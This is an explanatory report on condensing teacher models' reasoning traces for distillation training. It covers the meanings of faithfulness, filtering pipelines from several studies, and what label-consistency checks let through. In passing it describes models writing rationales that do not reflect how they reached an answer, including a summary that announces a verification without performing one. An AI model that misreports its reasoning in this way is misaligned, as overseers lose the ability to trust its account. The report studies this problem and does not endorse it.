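# Condensed reasoning in synthetic training data: how it is filtered and whether the filters measure faithfulness

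## What is condensed reasoning, and what can it be faithful to?

Condensed reasoning is a short explanation, often a paragraph or a single sentence, of how to get from a question to its answer. Developers make it by cutting down a longer explanation written by a language model, and they use it to train other language models. The original may run to thousands of words of trial, checking and backtracking, and the short version should keep the part that matters. It is hard to establish whether it does, partly because "faithful" has several meanings here, and a text can be faithful in one sense but not in others.

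### How a worked answer becomes training text

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. It is first trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever comes before. Supervised fine-tuning is a later, smaller round of training on examples that pair a prompt with a good response. RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* explains that the objective stays the same. However, developers mask out the prompt, so the model learns to write whatever is in the response and not the prompt.

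In the data this report covers, a strong model, the teacher, receives a question and writes out its reasoning, called the trace, before it answers. A second model, the student, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run, then trains on what the teacher wrote. The dataset also records a label for each question, which is the answer its makers take to be correct.

In an invented example, a courier charges £15 per kilogram up to a maximum of £250, and a customer asks what a 20 kg parcel costs. The label is £250, and someone has written "250" in the margin of the question. The teacher starts its trace by mentioning the margin note, then multiplies 20 by 15 to get 300, compares 300 with the maximum, and answers £250.

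Call the question x, the trace r and the label y. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, set out the usual recipe. For each x the teacher produces a trace r and an answer of its own, ŷ. Developers keep the example only if ŷ = y. They then adjust the student to minimise

L = −Σ log P_S(r, ŷ | x),

where P_S is the probability the student assigns and the sum runs over the examples that survived. In words, training makes the teacher's reasoning and answer as probable as possible for the student, given the question. The condition ŷ = y is the simplest label-consistency filter, a rule that keeps an example only if its reasoning leads to the label, states it, or in some judge's opinion supports it.

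Condensing adds one step. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, write it as a function that maps the trace to a shorter text. With r′ for the condensed rationale, this is

r′ = C(r; ρ, φ),

where ρ stands for how strongly to compress and φ for the choice of method, such as deleting parts of the trace or having a model rewrite it. The student trains on x, r′ and y, and never meets r. For a single example its loss splits in two:

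−log P_S(r′, y | x) = −log P_S(r′ | x) − log P_S(y | x, r′).

The first term falls as the student gets better at reproducing the rationale token by token, and the second falls as it gets better at giving the label from the question and the rationale. Neither term depends on whether r′ is true or on what happened inside the teacher. If the rationale contains a wrong price per kilogram, the student learns to write that wrong price. The student also has only the text to learn from. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that developers mostly train on sampled text because the teacher's underlying probabilities are often unavailable for proprietary models and because different model families tokenize text differently.

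### Why shorten the trace at all

Long traces take a lot of compute. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers. One teacher's traces averaged 1,750 characters on easy arithmetic and 18,734 on graduate-level science questions. Two other models then rewrote the traces to between 8.6% and 21.0% of their original length, depending on the pairing. Training on the short versions used 12–30% as many tokens and ran 2.0 to 7.6 times faster, and the resulting students wrote outputs 3 to 19 times shorter. However, students trained on the raw traces scored highest in every configuration.

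Output length matters most when someone is waiting for the answer. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the model card for an NVIDIA model that checks prompts and responses against a safety policy, reports that the model was trained on one-sentence reasoning traces "to improve latency", although the dataset also contains the original reasoning.

Students also pick up a teacher's habits along with its skill. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how distillation can encourage them to reproduce long and unnecessary reasoning. Training on shorter text can shorten their output. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026), students trained on full traces wrote an average of 189 tokens of reasoning on school mathematics problems, while students trained on traces pruned to 70% of their length wrote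 134. Lyu and colleagues found that when the original traces were short, the students' outputs shrank roughly in proportion to the training text, but that students trained on compressed versions of long traces wrote more than the length of that text would suggest.

### Faithful to what?

A developer who has shortened a trace will want to know whether the short version is faithful, but the word has several senses, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) says many researchers confuse. In older work on text generation, an output is faithful if its input supports it. In work on reasoning, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The survey also covers a study by Xu and colleagues that uses a third definition, counting an instance as faithful when the answer and the steps are both correct.

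The older sense fits condensing rather well, since a condensed rationale is a summary of a trace. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it distorted the source document or added information from outside it. Annotators found at least one of these problems in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries of news articles. Over 90% of the added information was also false, but Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept true additions that improved the summary. That tolerance is awkward for condensed reasoning, because a rewriting model that corrects a bad step without marking the change makes the rationale a less accurate record of the trace, even though the reasoning improves.

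This kind of test detects only additions. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an automatic judge to count a sentence as faithful only if the source supports every claim in it, so every sentence in a summary can pass even if the summary omits the document's most important fact. *ReFeed* (2025), a method for revising summaries, treats missing content as a separate fault, under completeness. A condensed rationale can have either fault, so fidelity to the trace means that r′ neither omits nor adds anything that matters, compared with r.

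The usual reference for faithfulness to a model's own process is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. A useful explanation can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's decisions by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with such a system because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. By the same reasoning, a student's improvement after training on a set of rationales is not evidence that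 they are faithful to the teacher's computation, which would require them to reflect the factors that produced the teacher's answer.

Neither sense covers whether the short text is enough for someone to reach the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) formalize this question in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They call reasoning sufficient when H(answer | reasoning), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the reasoning, is low. They add that sufficiency implies only that the text contains the information, not that the model relied on it.

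Training examples need a slightly different notion, because the student also always has the question, and because a sentence that only states the answer leaves no uncertainty about it. Answer sufficiency means that the condensed rationale contains what a reader needs, beyond the question, to reach the label. This depends on the reader. Someone who already knows how to apply a price cap needs only the question, so the relevant reader is one who can do arithmetic but has not yet seen how to combine the rate and the cap.

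### Three short versions of the parcel trace

Suppose three developers condense the parcel trace, with these (again invented) results:

- **A:** "20 × 15 = 300, above the maximum, so £250."
- **B:** "Applying the tariff gives £250."
- **C:** "20 × £12.50 = £250."

All three end at the label.

Version A is sound, and the reader just described could follow it to £250. But it omits the margin note, and whether that is a fault depends on what the text is for. The note is clutter if the text is meant to teach a student to price parcels. It may be the most important line in the trace for someone who wants to know why the teacher answered £250, because the teacher could have taken the figure from the margin without relying on the sum.

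Version B states the right figure without giving reasons that support it, which is called label leakage. Apart from "£250", it contains only information from the question. B would still do very well on H(answer | reasoning), as would any sentence that ends in the answer. It would probably also pass the summarisation test for additions, because the teacher did apply the tariff in its trace and arrive at £250.

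Version C is the misleading one. Its multiplication is correct, but its rate of £12.50 appears in neither the question nor the trace and is just 250 divided by 20. A reader who accepts the rate reaches the label, so C is sufficient in a narrow sense. But a student that learned this rate would price a 10 kg parcel at £125, while the tariff gives £150.

So a rationale can be sufficient without fidelity to the trace, as A is if the margin note matters. If the teacher copied the margin, A is sufficient without being faithful to the computation. Fidelity to the trace doesn't guarantee sufficiency either. If the teacher's whole trace had been "The margin has 250, so £250", a perfect condensation would keep exactly that, without explaining why the parcel costs £250. Fidelity to the trace also doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the computation. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that reasoning text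 can omit factors that affected the answer, and a faithful summary of that text would omit them too. If the margin did decide the answer in the original parcel example, "The teacher copied 250 from the margin" would be faithful to the computation, but it would give no reason to believe the price and would leave out the arithmetic that makes up most of the trace.

Jia and colleagues similarly describe their own properties as "logically independent". Besides sufficiency, they list completeness (given the reasoning, the prompt carries almost no further information about the answer) and necessity (changing the reasoning changes the answer). Both bear on faithfulness to the computation. They do not list fidelity to the trace because they consider a single text, rather than a text and its summary.

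Soundness is separate from faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls a trace valid when each step is correct by the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. It also notes that a trace can reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. If the teacher had really misread the rate as £12.50, C would report its computation exactly but would still be bad reasoning. A is valid whatever happened inside the teacher.

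### What a reader can and cannot check

A competent reader can judge soundness and answer sufficiency from the question, the label and r′. To judge fidelity to the trace, the reader also needs the trace. Reading cannot establish whether r′ is faithful to the computation because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) puts it, the model's decision-making process is "not directly observable", and researchers have to use proxies that rest on different assumptions.

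The measured rate of faithfulness depends on the proxy, even when everyone agrees on which sense of faithfulness to measure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three automatic classifiers to decide whether a model's reasoning acknowledged a hint planted in the question, in 10,276 cases where the model had changed its answer to match the hint. A search for telltale phrases counted 74.4% of the cases as acknowledging the hint. The same search backed by a panel of language models counted 82.6%, and a single language model, applied to the stricter question of whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%. The margin note in the parcel question is this kind of hint. A phrase search would find it in the trace and classify the trace as faithful, but a judge looking for dependence might well not, since the trace mentions the note only as a remark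 and the answer seems to come from the arithmetic.

Jacovi and Goldberg also say that an evaluation of faithfulness should not use correct answers supplied by people, because one should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. This rule is hard to reconcile with the standard recipe. If a teacher overlooked the cap, wrote "20 × 15 = 300, so £300" and really did compute the answer that way, its account would be faithful even though the answer is wrong. A label-consistency filter discards that account, and a filter that checks only the final figure keeps A, B and C.

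## How is reasoning condensed and checked in practice?

Developers can shorten a trace by deleting parts of it and keeping the rest word for word, or by having a language model write a new, shorter version. These methods fail in different ways, so they need different checks.

### Deleting and rewriting

To condense by deletion, a developer first splits the trace into units, r = (u₁, …, uₙ), which may be tokens, sentences or whole steps. A rule scores each unit for importance, and the developer removes the lowest-scoring units until the text is short enough. The result is a subsequence of r, in which the remaining units keep their original wording and order. For example, *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* pruned traces to 70% of their length.

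A program can confirm almost instantly that r′ is a subsequence of r. If the units are whole sentences, this guarantees that the teacher wrote every sentence in r′. Deleting sentences could not have produced Version C of the parcel trace, with its invented rate of £12.50. But deletion can still change the meaning. If the rule removes the middle sentence from "20 × 15 = 300, so £300. But the maximum is £250. So £250.", the student is trained on a trace in which £250 appears to follow from £300. When the units are tokens, removing a single "not" can reverse a claim.

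Deletion also works poorly when the target length is very short, because a trace may spread its reasoning over fifteen sentences, none of which makes sense alone. A rewriting model, which all the pipelines described below use, can merge them into one sentence, but it can also add, correct or replace content. No simple program detects such changes, so a person or another model has to compare the meaning of the rewrite with that of the original.

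### Where a check can sit

A developer can check the trace before condensing it, the condensed rationale afterwards, or both. Checking first avoids rewriting bad traces. Griot and colleagues, for instance, gave their rewriting models only traces with correct answers. But checking only the original trace cannot detect a fault that condensing introduces. If a sound parcel trace passes and the rewriting model then produces version C, the student model trains on C.

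A later check can catch the invented rate in C only if the reader has the question or the original trace, not just the label. Comparing the rationale with the trace takes the most work, because it means reading the long trace as well as the short rationale.

### NVIDIA's guardrail study

A guardrail model reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's response and decides whether each is harmful. Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, wanted to train guardrail models to reason before giving a verdict, but the existing datasets contained verdicts without reasoning. They used a teacher model to add reasoning to two of these datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, each of which has its own taxonomy (a list of the kinds of harmful content).

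The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. For each example, it received the taxonomy, the conversation and the correct labels, and was instructed to work out why the labels applied without mentioning them. Its traces are therefore rationales for labels it had already seen. Oddly, the template asked why the prompt and response "fall into the harmful categories" and had no separate wording for harmless conversations.

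Sreedhar and colleagues then read 100 traces by hand. They often found repetitive phrasing, overthinking and, despite the instruction, explicit mentions of the labels. To filter out these faults, they used search patterns for the wording of overthinking and label leakage, a detector for repeated runs of words, and a language model as a judge. They had the teacher regenerate traces and repeated the reading and filtering several times, but they do not report how many traces each filter rejected. A search pattern for phrases such as "the ground truth label" cannot catch a trace that works backwards from the right verdict without mentioning the label.

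These steps all applied to the full traces, which averaged 15 sentences. DeepSeek-R1 condensed each trace by rephrasing or summarising it to fit a fixed limit of between one and ten sentences. The one-sentence versions averaged 15 tokens, compared with about 300 for the full traces.

A trace can meet a limit on sentences by using very long ones, so Sreedhar and colleagues measured how the word count changed with the budget. It rose as the budget rose, and they concluded that the shorter traces contain less content. This is the only check they report after condensing. It shows that the text got shorter, but not which content was removed or whether the remaining sentence still gives a reason. Version B of the parcel trace, "Applying the tariff gives £250", would easily fit a 15-token budget. They don't describe rerunning the leakage filters on the short versions, and they list the lack of a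 thorough analysis of the traces' correctness as a limitation.

### What the one-sentence traces did for the students

The main students were copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The table shows F1 scores for detecting harmful content, for students trained on WildGuardMix. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags), and a perfect score is 1.

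| Training text | Ordinary safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA | Custom-policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.845 |
| One-sentence traces | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.837 | 0.854 |
| Full traces, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.879 | 0.862 | 0.871 |
| Full traces, whole training set | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.878 |

On ordinary safety tests, a student trained on one-sentence reasoning did as well as one trained on the full trace. This isn't strong evidence for the short versions, because a student trained on labels alone scored only 0.009 lower. If reasoning adds so little on these tests, a sentence could lose most of the trace's content without much effect on the score.

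The custom-policy tests, which give the model new rules at inference time, are more informative. DynaGuardrail covers general AI safety, bans on financial and tax advice, and prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Much of this overlaps with the taxonomy used in training. CoSA sets rules for particular settings, such as a game studio or a film production, where slurs or graphic descriptions may be acceptable. These rules can directly contradict what the student learned.

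The whole loss was on CoSA, where the score fell from 0.882 with full traces to 0.837 with one-sentence traces, while DynaGuardrail stayed at 0.876. Within CoSA, the score fell from 0.865 to 0.765 for game development and from 0.947 to 0.850 for book publishing, but rose from 0.788 to 0.815 for a public prosecutor's office. Compared with labels-only training, full traces raised the CoSA score by 0.064 and one-sentence traces raised it by 0.019.

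A possible explanation is that a sentence like "this falls under violence" is enough when the rules are familiar. If the policy allows violence in games, the student also has to compare the rule with the case, and the summary may have left that step out. Sreedhar and colleagues did not test this.

The loss on CoSA is larger than the run-to-run noise, but not by a huge margin. The gap is 0.045, and across four runs of the same trained model the standard deviation was 0.020 with full-length reasoning and 0.008 with one sentence. The gap shrinks to 0.025 against the student trained on 5,000 full traces. The loss recurred in two other setups. The CoSA score fell from 0.848 to 0.810 when the training data came from Aegis 2.0, and from 0.837 to 0.819 when the student was Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google. But Gemma's DynaGuardrail score rose from 0.830 to 0.866, which lifted its custom-policy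 average from 0.834 to 0.840, although the study describes a small drop on custom policies. The evidence therefore points to a loss on policies like those in CoSA, not on custom policies in general.

Other training data can make up some of the difference. Sreedhar and colleagues added 1,080 dialogues in which a chatbot has to keep to permitted topics, with reasoning from the same teacher. The student trained on one-sentence reasoning then scored 0.867 on CoSA and 0.876 on the custom-policy average. Compared with a model that gives only a verdict, full reasoning added 170.7% to the time per example, and one-sentence reasoning added 34.9%.

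### The Nemotron releases

NVIDIA used the one-sentence method in a product in November 2025. According to *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, the company fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on about 36,000 samples, with traces explaining the correct labels. The model card lists only Qwen3-32B as the source of the traces in one place but adds DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b in another. Its description of the training data doesn't mention any check of the one-sentence traces against the originals.

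Users can switch the model's reasoning off, which allows a comparison within a single model. On ordinary safety tests, the model scored 0.848 with reasoning off and 0.842 with it on. On custom policies, reasoning raised the average from 0.857 to 0.868, with most of the gain coming from CoSA (0.846 to 0.862). One-sentence reasoning therefore helped a little on unfamiliar rules, though the earlier study suggests that longer reasoning would help more.

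The card also includes sample outputs. In one, a user asks how to shoplift, and the chatbot declines, adding only that shoplifting is illegal and unethical. The guardrail model correctly classifies the request as harmful and the response as unharmful, but its reasoning wrongly describes the response as offering "an ethical alternative". This text is a student model's output, not a training example, but if a teacher model had written it, a label-consistency filter would have accepted it because both labels are correct.

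Another developer did filter after the condensing step. *Railz-R*, a guardrail model with 0.6 billion parameters, reuses NVIDIA's short traces but keeps only those that match the correct label. This filter tests the text that the student will see, but only for agreement with the label, so it would also accept the shoplifting rationale. Railz-R also writes its explanation after its verdict, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the verdict.

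In June 2026, NVIDIA merged the reasoning model with a guardrail that also handles images. The training data for the resulting *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) includes concise traces derived from the earlier dataset. It also includes custom-policy reasoning, for which NVIDIA lists two newer teachers, Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3-next-80B. NVIDIA's description of the data again mentions no check on the traces.

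The benefit of reasoning is harder to see in this release. With thinking on, the CoSA score for game development rose from 0.72 to 0.83, but the score for film production fell from 0.86 to 0.73. The simple average over the five CoSA settings was 0.824 without thinking and 0.828 with it, while the average over the four parts of DynaGuardrail dropped slightly, from 0.878 to 0.870. The sample trace on the card is no longer a single sentence. It responds to a user's question about dietary supplements for cholesterol and establishes fairly quickly that the policy allows general health advice. More of the trace is about whether the output should include a line for the chatbot's response, although there is no such response. NVIDIA mixed several kinds of reasoning data in this release, so the scores can't isolate the effect of the condensed traces.

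### ether0: keeping the order of thoughts

One chemistry pipeline used no label filter when condensing the reasoning. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in ordinary language and answers with molecules written in SMILES, a notation that encodes a molecule's structure as a line of text. Most of its training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that score well, so the teacher's reasoning only had to give it a reasonable starting point.

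DeepSeek-R1 attempted a subset of the problems, with up to 8,192 tokens for each. Narayanan and colleagues kept a trace if its answer was in the right format and used valid notation, and a judge approved the reasoning. They considered also rejecting traces with wrong answers, but DeepSeek-R1 was right less than 1% of the time on many tasks, so almost no traces would have remained for those tasks. They also cite earlier work suggesting that even inaccurate reasoning can serve as a starting point.

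The judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, was instructed to mark reasoning as good if it was complete and relevant and justified the answer "without presuming the answer beforehand", and as bad if it was trivial or used the answer to justify itself. This is almost the reverse of a label-consistency filter, because a trace should fail if it assumes the right molecule but can pass if it reaches a wrong one without assuming it. Narayanan and colleagues report that the judge removed only a few examples. They give no error rate for it, so it is unclear whether few traces assumed the answer or the judge missed those that did.

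The next step was to condense the reasoning, because early experiments had shown that long reasoning slowed reinforcement learning without improving accuracy. The rewriting was done by Mistral-Small-24B, the same model that was about to be trained, so what was kept depended on a model with no special training in chemistry. Its instructions were much more detailed than a sentence budget. It had to open with the same words as the original, keep the thoughts in order, and preserve every equation and SMILES string. It also had to keep habits of reasoning, such as verifying a result or backtracking from a failed approach, but shorten them where they were long.

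The procedure produced 14,021 condensed traces, and the paper describes no check on them. Some instructions would have been easy to test. For example, a program could extract each SMILES string from the original trace and look for it in the summary. The instruction about habits is harder to test and riskier. A summary can keep "Let me check" and a favourable result but drop the check itself, so that a student model learns to announce a verification without doing one.

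Later, after separate models had learned groups of tasks by reinforcement learning, Narayanan and colleagues kept only those models' correct responses and used a second judge to filter out badly written reasoning. They prompted this judge to check for typos, foreign characters and relevance, but not to assess scientific accuracy. Filtering raised test scores by a few percentage points. As a side effect, the model began to use Cyrillic characters once the judge had removed text with Arabic ones, so the team added a pattern search for other scripts. The filtered responses were not summaries, but the team combined them with the original condensed traces for the next round of training.

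Five chemistry experts also each rated 15 reasoning traces from the finished ether0 model. One question was whether the model reached its answer through the trace alone. The ratings give some evidence about ether0's own writing, but they don't measure whether the summaries matched what DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

### R3: people compare the summaries with the traces

Reward models score other models' answers, usually for use in training. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that reason about an answer using a rubric, a written description of what each score means. They selected 20,000 examples from a pool of more than 4 million and gave DeepSeek-R1 the task, the answer or answers to judge, and the rubric. Unlike the teacher in the NVIDIA study, DeepSeek-R1 did not see the correct score. It wrote a trace, a score and a short explanation.

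About a fifth of the traces were too wordy or repetitive. When the teacher's whole output exceeded 4,096 tokens, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, shortened the trace. Its instructions were to cut redundant loops of thinking and preserve the tone, style and progression of thought. Most of the training text therefore stayed as the teacher wrote it.

After condensing the traces, Anugraha and colleagues applied a label filter that discarded every example where the score from the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, differed from the correct one, which left 13,772 examples. This filter did not test the condensed text, because it used the score that DeepSeek-R1 had given before the trace was shortened. An example whose summary argued for a 4 would still have passed if the recorded score and the correct score were both 2. A second filter removed easy examples, meaning those that a small model scored correctly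 five times out of five without reasoning, and left 3,949.

In a separate check, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of about 2% of this final set. On a scale from 1 to 3, the traces averaged 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence, over 93 ratings. The summaries averaged 2.8 for faithfulness to the original trace and 2.7 for similarity of style, over 84 ratings. A faithfulness score of 3 meant the summary captured every core step without distortion, 2 allowed minor omissions, and 1 meant it omitted key reasoning or introduced incorrect logic. The faithfulness rating is a direct test of fidelity to the trace, covering both omissions and additions, and neither the NVIDIA study nor the ether0 paper reports a comparable one.

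Some summaries were bad despite the high average scores. One rater's 20 faithfulness scores had a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If the scores were whole numbers, at least three of them must have been 1s. Another rater's six scores (mean 2.7, standard deviation 0.8) must include at least one more. So at least four of the 84 summaries, or nearly 5%, got the score for missing key reasoning or wrong logic, even though all 84 had already passed the label filter. The raters were also judging their own dataset, and the published figures don't include a measure of how much they agreed with one another.

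The scale also depends heavily on the rater's judgment. In one summarised trace printed in the paper, the teacher scores an answer that claims there are 30 prime numbers between 1 and 100. The teacher gives the correct figure, 25, criticises the answer for not listing or verifying the primes, and awards the lowest score. The summarised trace does not list the primes either. If the original trace had counted them one by one, a rater would have to decide whether the count was a core step or one of the redundant loops that GPT-4.1 mini was supposed to cut.

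## What does a check against the label let through?

The faults a label-consistency filter misses depend on which text it compares with the label. The usual version checks only the teacher's final answer. Others check the condensed rationale, sometimes using a second model.

### Four ways to check

A teacher-answer check keeps an example if the teacher's answer ŷ equals the label y, regardless of the reasoning. A stated-label check looks for an answer in the condensed rationale and compares it with y. The stated-label check would catch a rewrite that ends in the wrong price, but not versions B and C of the parcel trace, which end in £250.

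A second-reader check gives the question and the condensed rationale to another model and keeps the example if that model answers y. The second model can do this without using the reasoning, so the check does not reliably test answer sufficiency. It may solve an easy question unaided, or copy the answer if the rationale contains it. Version B, "Applying the tariff gives £250", would pass for either reason.

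In a judge check, a model receives the question, the rationale and the label, and decides whether the rationale supports the label. A careful judge would reject version B because it gives no reasons, and version C because its £12.50 rate is invented. But a lenient judge might accept both, since the label already gives it the expected conclusion.

The teacher-answer check goes back to STaR (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. In STaR, a model acts as its own teacher:

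1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every question in a dataset.
2. The developer keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer shows it the correct answer as a hint and asks for a new rationale, again keeping those that end correctly.
4. The developer removes the hints, trains the original model on everything kept, and repeats the process with the improved model.

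Without step 3, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails. But the hint is removed from the training example, so the model appears to have found the answer by itself. Zelikman and colleagues also warned that the method collects many poor rationales when a guess is likely to be right, as with yes-or-no questions.

### How many flawed traces pass by luck

The effect of guessing is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share s of the traces is sound and always reaches the label, and that a flawed trace reaches it with probability c. The flawed share of what the filter keeps is then

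F = (1 − s)c / (s + (1 − s)c).

The table applies this to 1,000 traces, of which 600 are sound.

| Situation | Chance that a flawed trace passes | Sound traces kept | Flawed traces kept | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended answer, guesses rarely right | 1% | 600 | 4 | 0.7% |
| Four options | 25% | 600 | 100 | 14% |
| Two options | 50% | 600 | 200 | 25% |
| Teacher saw the label | 100% | 600 | 400 | 40% |

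The check works very well for open-ended answers but rather poorly for two-way verdicts such as "harmful" and "unharmful". If the teacher has seen the label and always gives it as the answer, the check removes nothing, and the share of flawed reasoning stays at 40%.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse on hard questions. If a teacher can't solve a four-option question and guesses at random 16 times, the chance that at least one attempt matches the label is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. On average four attempts will match, all with flawed reasoning. A developer who samples until something passes will therefore collect training examples even for questions the teacher can't solve.

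Real mistakes are less random than this. A teacher that copies the note in the margin of the parcel question gets £250 every time, so c is 1 for that fault. A teacher that overlooks the price cap gets £300 every time, so c is 0. In practice, the check removes only the faults that change the answer.

### What a judge's scores measure

A judge check should do better, since the judge at least reads the reasoning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used one to evaluate student models. Its method, CoPeD, uses gpt-3.5-turbo as the teacher and trains a student to answer from correct rationales and to repair wrong ones. Two judges, ChatGPT and GPT-4, then assessed whether each rationale supported an answer. The paper calls the score "faithfulness" when this was the student's own answer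 and "soundness" when it was the label.

| Who wrote the rationale | "Faithfulness": ChatGPT | "Faithfulness": GPT-4 | "Soundness": ChatGPT | "Soundness": GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 86.6% | 86.9% | 74.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, standard training | 80.5% | 67.9% | 64.0% | 54.5% |
| Student, CoPeD | 83.8% | 78.5% | 72.6% | 67.9% |

The "faithfulness" score measures whether a text agrees with the answer it accompanies. A model that guessed and then wrote a matching argument would score perfectly, so a high score is very weak evidence that the text reflects the model's computation. The "soundness" score is the same as the judge check. A rationale with false premises can score well on it if those premises support the label.

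The scores are still useful as measures of agreement. In the judges' view, about 13% of the teacher's rationales didn't support even the teacher's own answer, which a check against that answer can't detect. The judges also differed in strictness. For the student with standard training, ChatGPT accepted 80.5% of the rationales and GPT-4 only 67.9%, so two developers running the same filter with different judges could end up with noticeably different datasets.

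Xie and colleagues selected their training data by treating a rationale as correct if its answer matched the label, rather than by using these judges. They list this as a limitation, since a faulty rationale can precede a right answer and a plausible one can precede a wrong answer. To compensate, they gave less weight to examples whose rationale or answer was hard for the student model to predict.

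### What the check throws away

The opposite error, discarding sound reasoning, happens whenever the label is wrong. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 traces belong to four-option questions with wrong labels, with the same mix of sound and flawed reasoning as before. The filter discards all 60 sound traces because they reach the true answer. About ten of the 40 flawed traces match the wrong label by luck, so the student trains only on flawed reasoning for these questions. The flawed share of the whole filtered dataset rises only from 14% to 16%, so the problem is easy to overlook.

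A teacher model that is given a wrong label has to write a rationale supporting it. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) found that incorrect labels led to redundant and incoherent rationales, so they cleaned the labels before generating any reasoning. Three commercial models voted on the label for each example, and people reviewed the cases where the majority disagreed with the recorded label.

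Even when the labels are right, filtering by correct answers discards data on hard questions because the teacher often gets them wrong, which is why the ether0 team didn't use this filter. Where the teacher succeeds more often, the filter still shifts the dataset towards the questions the teacher answers correctly most often.

The reasoning behind a wrong answer may also be partly good. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, had three Qwen models check about 316,000 claims against the labels "real" and "fake". Each model wrote a series of verification steps and then a verdict. To estimate what a step contributed, Wang and colleagues removed it and calculated

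Δ = log P(ŷ | x, E) − log P(ŷ | x, E without the step),

where E is the rationale and P is the probability that another language model gives to the verdict after reading it. If Δ is negative, this reader was more confident in the verdict without the step.

In rationales with correct verdicts, 42.85% of the steps had a negative Δ, meaning that they counted against the verdict, so at most 57% favoured the true label. In rationales with wrong verdicts, 41.55% of the steps had a negative Δ, and these favoured the true label because there were only two possible verdicts. The difference is real, but much smaller than one would expect from a check that accepts every rationale in the first group and rejects every one in the second.

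These figures measure how a step affects a reader, not whether the step is true, and most of the effects were close to zero. An honest rationale that mentions evidence against its conclusion will contain a step with a negative Δ, and that step may make the rationale better.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that very few correct rationales are sufficient, because only 12.9% passed their test with four steps or fewer. The test counts how many of the most useful steps a reader needs to be about as confident as with the whole rationale. This measures how concentrated the support is, so a long rationale could fail even if it fully justifies the verdict. The paper's formula is also stricter than it looks. It requires the log-probability to reach 0.99 times its value for the full rationale, and since log-probabilities are negative, the selected steps have to make the reader slightly more confident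 than the full text does.

### Does filtering produce better students?

Experiments have given mixed results on whether removing some of the flawed examples helps. The OpenThoughts project ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on building reasoning datasets, and *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* reports several on filtering answers. For each filter, the team generated 63,200 answers with DeepSeek-R1, applied the filter, and drew 31,600 examples from what was left. They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and tested it on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science.

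On mathematics questions, no filter beat a random half of the data. The student trained on the random half averaged 64.8 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 65.6 for the student trained on all 63,200 answers and 61.4 for the one trained on answers a GPT model had verified. The standard errors were about 1 point, so the loss from verification is probably not just noise, but the gap between the random half and the full set could be. For code, the best filter was a small text classifier, and for science it was keeping the longest answers, but training on everything did about as well in both. The project trained its final 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples with no answer filter, and that model beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests.

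These results don't quite settle whether to check against a label. The paper describes two ways to estimate correctness when there is no trusted answer: verification by a language model and majority consensus among sampled answers. A verifier that makes mistakes will remove good examples along with bad ones. Filtering may also have made the data easier, because a verifier is presumably most likely to reject answers to hard questions. The same project found that choosing harder questions improved students.

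The OpenThoughts examples also contained full traces. A student model can learn how to set up a problem and check its work from a trace of several thousand words, even if the final answer is wrong. It can learn very little else from a one-sentence rationale with a wrong answer, so results suggesting that long traces don't need filtering may not carry over to condensed ones.

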